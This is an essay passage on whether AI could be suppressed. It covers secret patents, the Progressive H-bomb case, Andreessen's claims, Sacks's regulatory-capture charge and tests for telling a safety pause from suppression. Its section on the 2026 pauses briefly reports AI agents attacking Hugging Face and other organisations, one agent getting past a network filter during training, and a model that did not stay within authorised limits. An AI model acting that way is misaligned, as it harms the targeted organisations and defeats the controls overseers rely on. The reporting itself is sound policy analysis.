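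Buying a competitor to shut it down is much less likely to work in AI than in pharmaceuticals. A drug patent stops others from making the same molecule, but a company that bought and closed an AI laboratory could not stop the laboratory's former staff, or anyone else, from training a similar model. The company would also pay the whole cost of removing a competitor, while its other rivals shared the benefit. A rich company might hold back a promising method for a year or two this way, but it could not suppress a technology that several others were already developing.

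### Secret patents

Governments can suppress an invention by law. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office sends sensitive applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that an order lasts a year but an agency can have it renewed repeatedly. The inventor can petition for its removal, but the Patent Office passes the petition to the defence agency for a decision. The office expects only about five petitions a year.

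An inventor who deliberately discloses an invention under a secrecy order can go to prison for two years. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* adds that inventors can claim compensation but struggle to prove their losses, because the order also stops them from finding the customers and investors who would show what the invention was worth.

FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's count of 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 356 of them new. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024) gives the latest figure, 6,543 for 2025. That page is a weak source and is dated earlier than its own figures, but it lists 102 new orders and 30 cancelled ones, which exactly account for the increase of 72 from FAS's total.

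These numbers don't mean that the government is hiding more than 6,000 finished inventions that would transform ordinary life. FAS (2016) reported that most orders cover inventions the government had supported, and agencies may be using many of them. Of the new orders in 2024, 145 were the mildest type, which mainly controls exports. Only 18 of the orders in 2025 fell on private inventors without government backing. The law's test is also harm to national security, so an agency can't openly use an order to protect an industry from competition. Outsiders can't easily check that agencies respect this limit, because the government had not released the criteria it uses, as FAS noted of the 2018 figures.

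The act does little to restrict frontier AI because it applies to patent applications, and companies can keep their weights and training methods as trade secrets instead.

### Information that is "born secret"

American law goes further with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about how to design them or produce their fuel is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. This "born secret" rule appears to cover even an idea that a private citizen works out from public books.

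The best-known test of the rule came in 1979, when Howard Morland, a freelance writer, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb without access to classified documents and wrote an article about it for a magazine called The Progressive. The government sued, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. In September, while the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same design. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in November. No higher court ever decided whether the rule was constitutional.

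The government silenced one magazine for six months, but the injunction became useless once a second amateur found a publisher. AI research would be harder to contain because far more people understand it and much of it is already public.

### Andreessen's story about classified mathematics

In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed that officials had threatened to treat AI in much the same way. He told Bari Weiss of The Free Press that, in meetings that year, members of the Biden administration had said they planned to let a few large companies develop AI under close government control. He said they advised him not to fund AI start-ups, which were "not going to be allowed to exist" (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). By his account, when he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public, they answered that the government had classified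 whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

This is one man's account of private meetings. All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration* reports that OpenAI's chief executive disputed it, though OpenAI was widely understood to be one of the companies that would have benefited from what Andreessen described. Andreessen's firm had invested in AI start-ups, he had published an essay against regulating AI in 2023, and The Free Press noted that he had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. None of this shows that he invented the conversation, but he could easily have taken a warning or a clumsy historical comparison as a threat.

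The administration's public measures were much milder. Biden's 2023 order made developers report on large models but did not classify their methods. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials would probably have needed a new law like the Atomic Energy Act to classify a private company's mathematics. The comparison with physics has some basis, since the United States kept its research on controlled nuclear fusion secret until 1958, but government scientists continued that research. Even if Andreessen remembered correctly, he was describing a state monopoly more than an attempt to end AI.

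### The pauses of 2026

The first large AI developers to stop parts of their own work did so voluntarily. After OpenAI learned in July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

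A broader pause followed in September, after an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By November 19, as Zvi noted, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Customers therefore waited only weeks for a new flagship model, which hardly counts as suppression.

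In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together, with embedded evaluators to check that they did. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile account, he also wanted Congress to require transparency and independent audits. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so he suggested that the government mediate their talks or at least make them possible.

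Amodei's safety argument is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous and thinks the concern may well be genuine. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

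### Sacks's charge of self-interest

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down without asking for anything in return. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, so they need neither an antitrust exemption nor evaluators to police the companies behind them. If they refused to slow down without their preferred rules, he wrote, it would show that they wanted "regulatory capture", or regulation that works to their own advantage.

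Sacks had made this charge for at least a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic compilation, includes his prediction in August that official testing before release would become a "DMV for AI", with models queuing like American drivers renewing their licences. He would instead rely on product liability, making companies pay for damage their models caused. Constantin (2026) observes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union has already chosen strict liability, with rules that start on December 9. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it is a poor remedy for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible or leave no survivors to sue it.

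His strongest argument concerns cost. A $20 million annual audit would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40% for a company with $50 million in annual revenue. Legislators can deal with this by exempting small companies, as California did with the revenue threshold in SB 53. But an exemption would not help a rival just above the threshold, or one that needed official approval to catch up.

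Fear of a cartel is also reasonable. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of delaying the installation of pollution controls through an agreement to share research on them. The companies settled without admitting the charge. Competitors who cooperate in the name of safety can therefore end up suppressing a technology, though the technology in that case was the safety equipment itself.

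Sacks is less convincing when he says that the companies can just stop. He told CBS News "If you can't control it, then don't do it", but in the same interview he warned that China would race ahead if America paused all development. That warning is close to Amodei's reason for wanting an agreement. Sacks also treats METR, the evaluator that Amodei named, as too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. The connections deserve scrutiny, but METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, including its view that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI had sped up the company's research.

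Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that Anthropic is sincere, because its founders started the company out of fear of AI. It adds that calling for regulation helps Anthropic recruit researchers. If so, Amodei has both sincere and self-interested reasons to call for regulation, and nobody can learn much about the policy by guessing which matter more to him.

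### How to tell a safety pause from suppression

Looking at the terms of a pause is more useful than looking at its supporters' motives. The table applies five tests to OpenAI's pause in September.

| Test | A safety pause | Suppression | OpenAI in September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public reasons | Names a danger that others can assess | Relies on secret or shifting reasons | Largely passes, since it described the incident |
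| Outside verification | Lets independent people confirm that work has stopped | Asks the public to trust those in charge | Largely fails, since its agreement with METR came in November |
| Equal application | Binds everyone who poses the same danger | Spares those who made the rule | Fails as an industry measure, since rivals carried on |
| End condition | States what would allow work to resume | Has no end, or one that keeps moving | Partly passes, since it awaited better safeguards but judged them itself |
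| No private use meanwhile | Stops the owner's risky use too | Denies the technology only to others | Partly passes, since it covered internal work with tools but not every use |

The last test matters most for anyone worried about a monopoly. A company that shelves a product but lets the same model design its successor has lengthened its release gap without slowing development. An outsider who knew only that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale could not tell this from a real pause. Evaluators would need records of what the company's chips were running, including any unannounced models.

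A rule that applies equally to every company can still favour the leader. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, the leader would stay ahead for longer. A cap on how capable any model may be would let the others catch up until they reached the cap. A leader that accepted such a cap would give up its advantage, which is better evidence of good faith than publishing another essay. A unilateral pause is also evidence of good faith, because the company loses sales and time while its rivals continue.

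A pause can fail one test for an innocent reason. For example, a company might have to keep a software weakness secret until someone fixes it. But the public can learn very little from the word "safety" if the reasons stay secret, nobody outside can check the pause, and the owner goes on using the technology.

### Why everyone would have to comply

A single company can delay its own model, and a single government can close the laboratories on its territory, but neither can suppress a technology for long if somebody else is able and willing to build it. Vinge made this argument about bans in 1993.

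Suppose five projects could build some dangerous system, and each has an independent 95% chance of complying with a ban in any year. The chance that all five comply would be 77% for one year, but only about 8% for ten years. With twenty capable projects, the chance of full compliance would be 36% in the first year. The number of capable projects would probably grow. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $4 million in five years, and many more groups could afford it.

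Those figures leave out the chance that someone stops a violator in time. Governments that detected a forbidden project early could shut it down or threaten its backers, so a ban with inspectors could outlast one that relied on promises. But the reward for cheating would grow as others complied, because the last project still running would have the technology to itself. An elite that only wanted to protect its position would have to trust rival elites not to cheat.

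The United States and China, the two most important governments, have not agreed to any such ban. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, while Zvi notes that Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects Beijing to crack down on AI. Even if it did, American companies would still have to comply, and existing open-weight models would remain on computers around the world.

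Japan's Tokugawa rulers were unusually well placed to hold back change. They governed an island country, and for more than two centuries they limited foreign trade and kept out most foreigners, partly to prevent upheavals that might strengthen their rivals. But they could not stop other countries from developing new technology, and in 1853 a US fleet with steam warships arrived in Tokyo Bay. Within fifteen years the Tokugawa government had fallen, and its successors industrialised as fast as they could.
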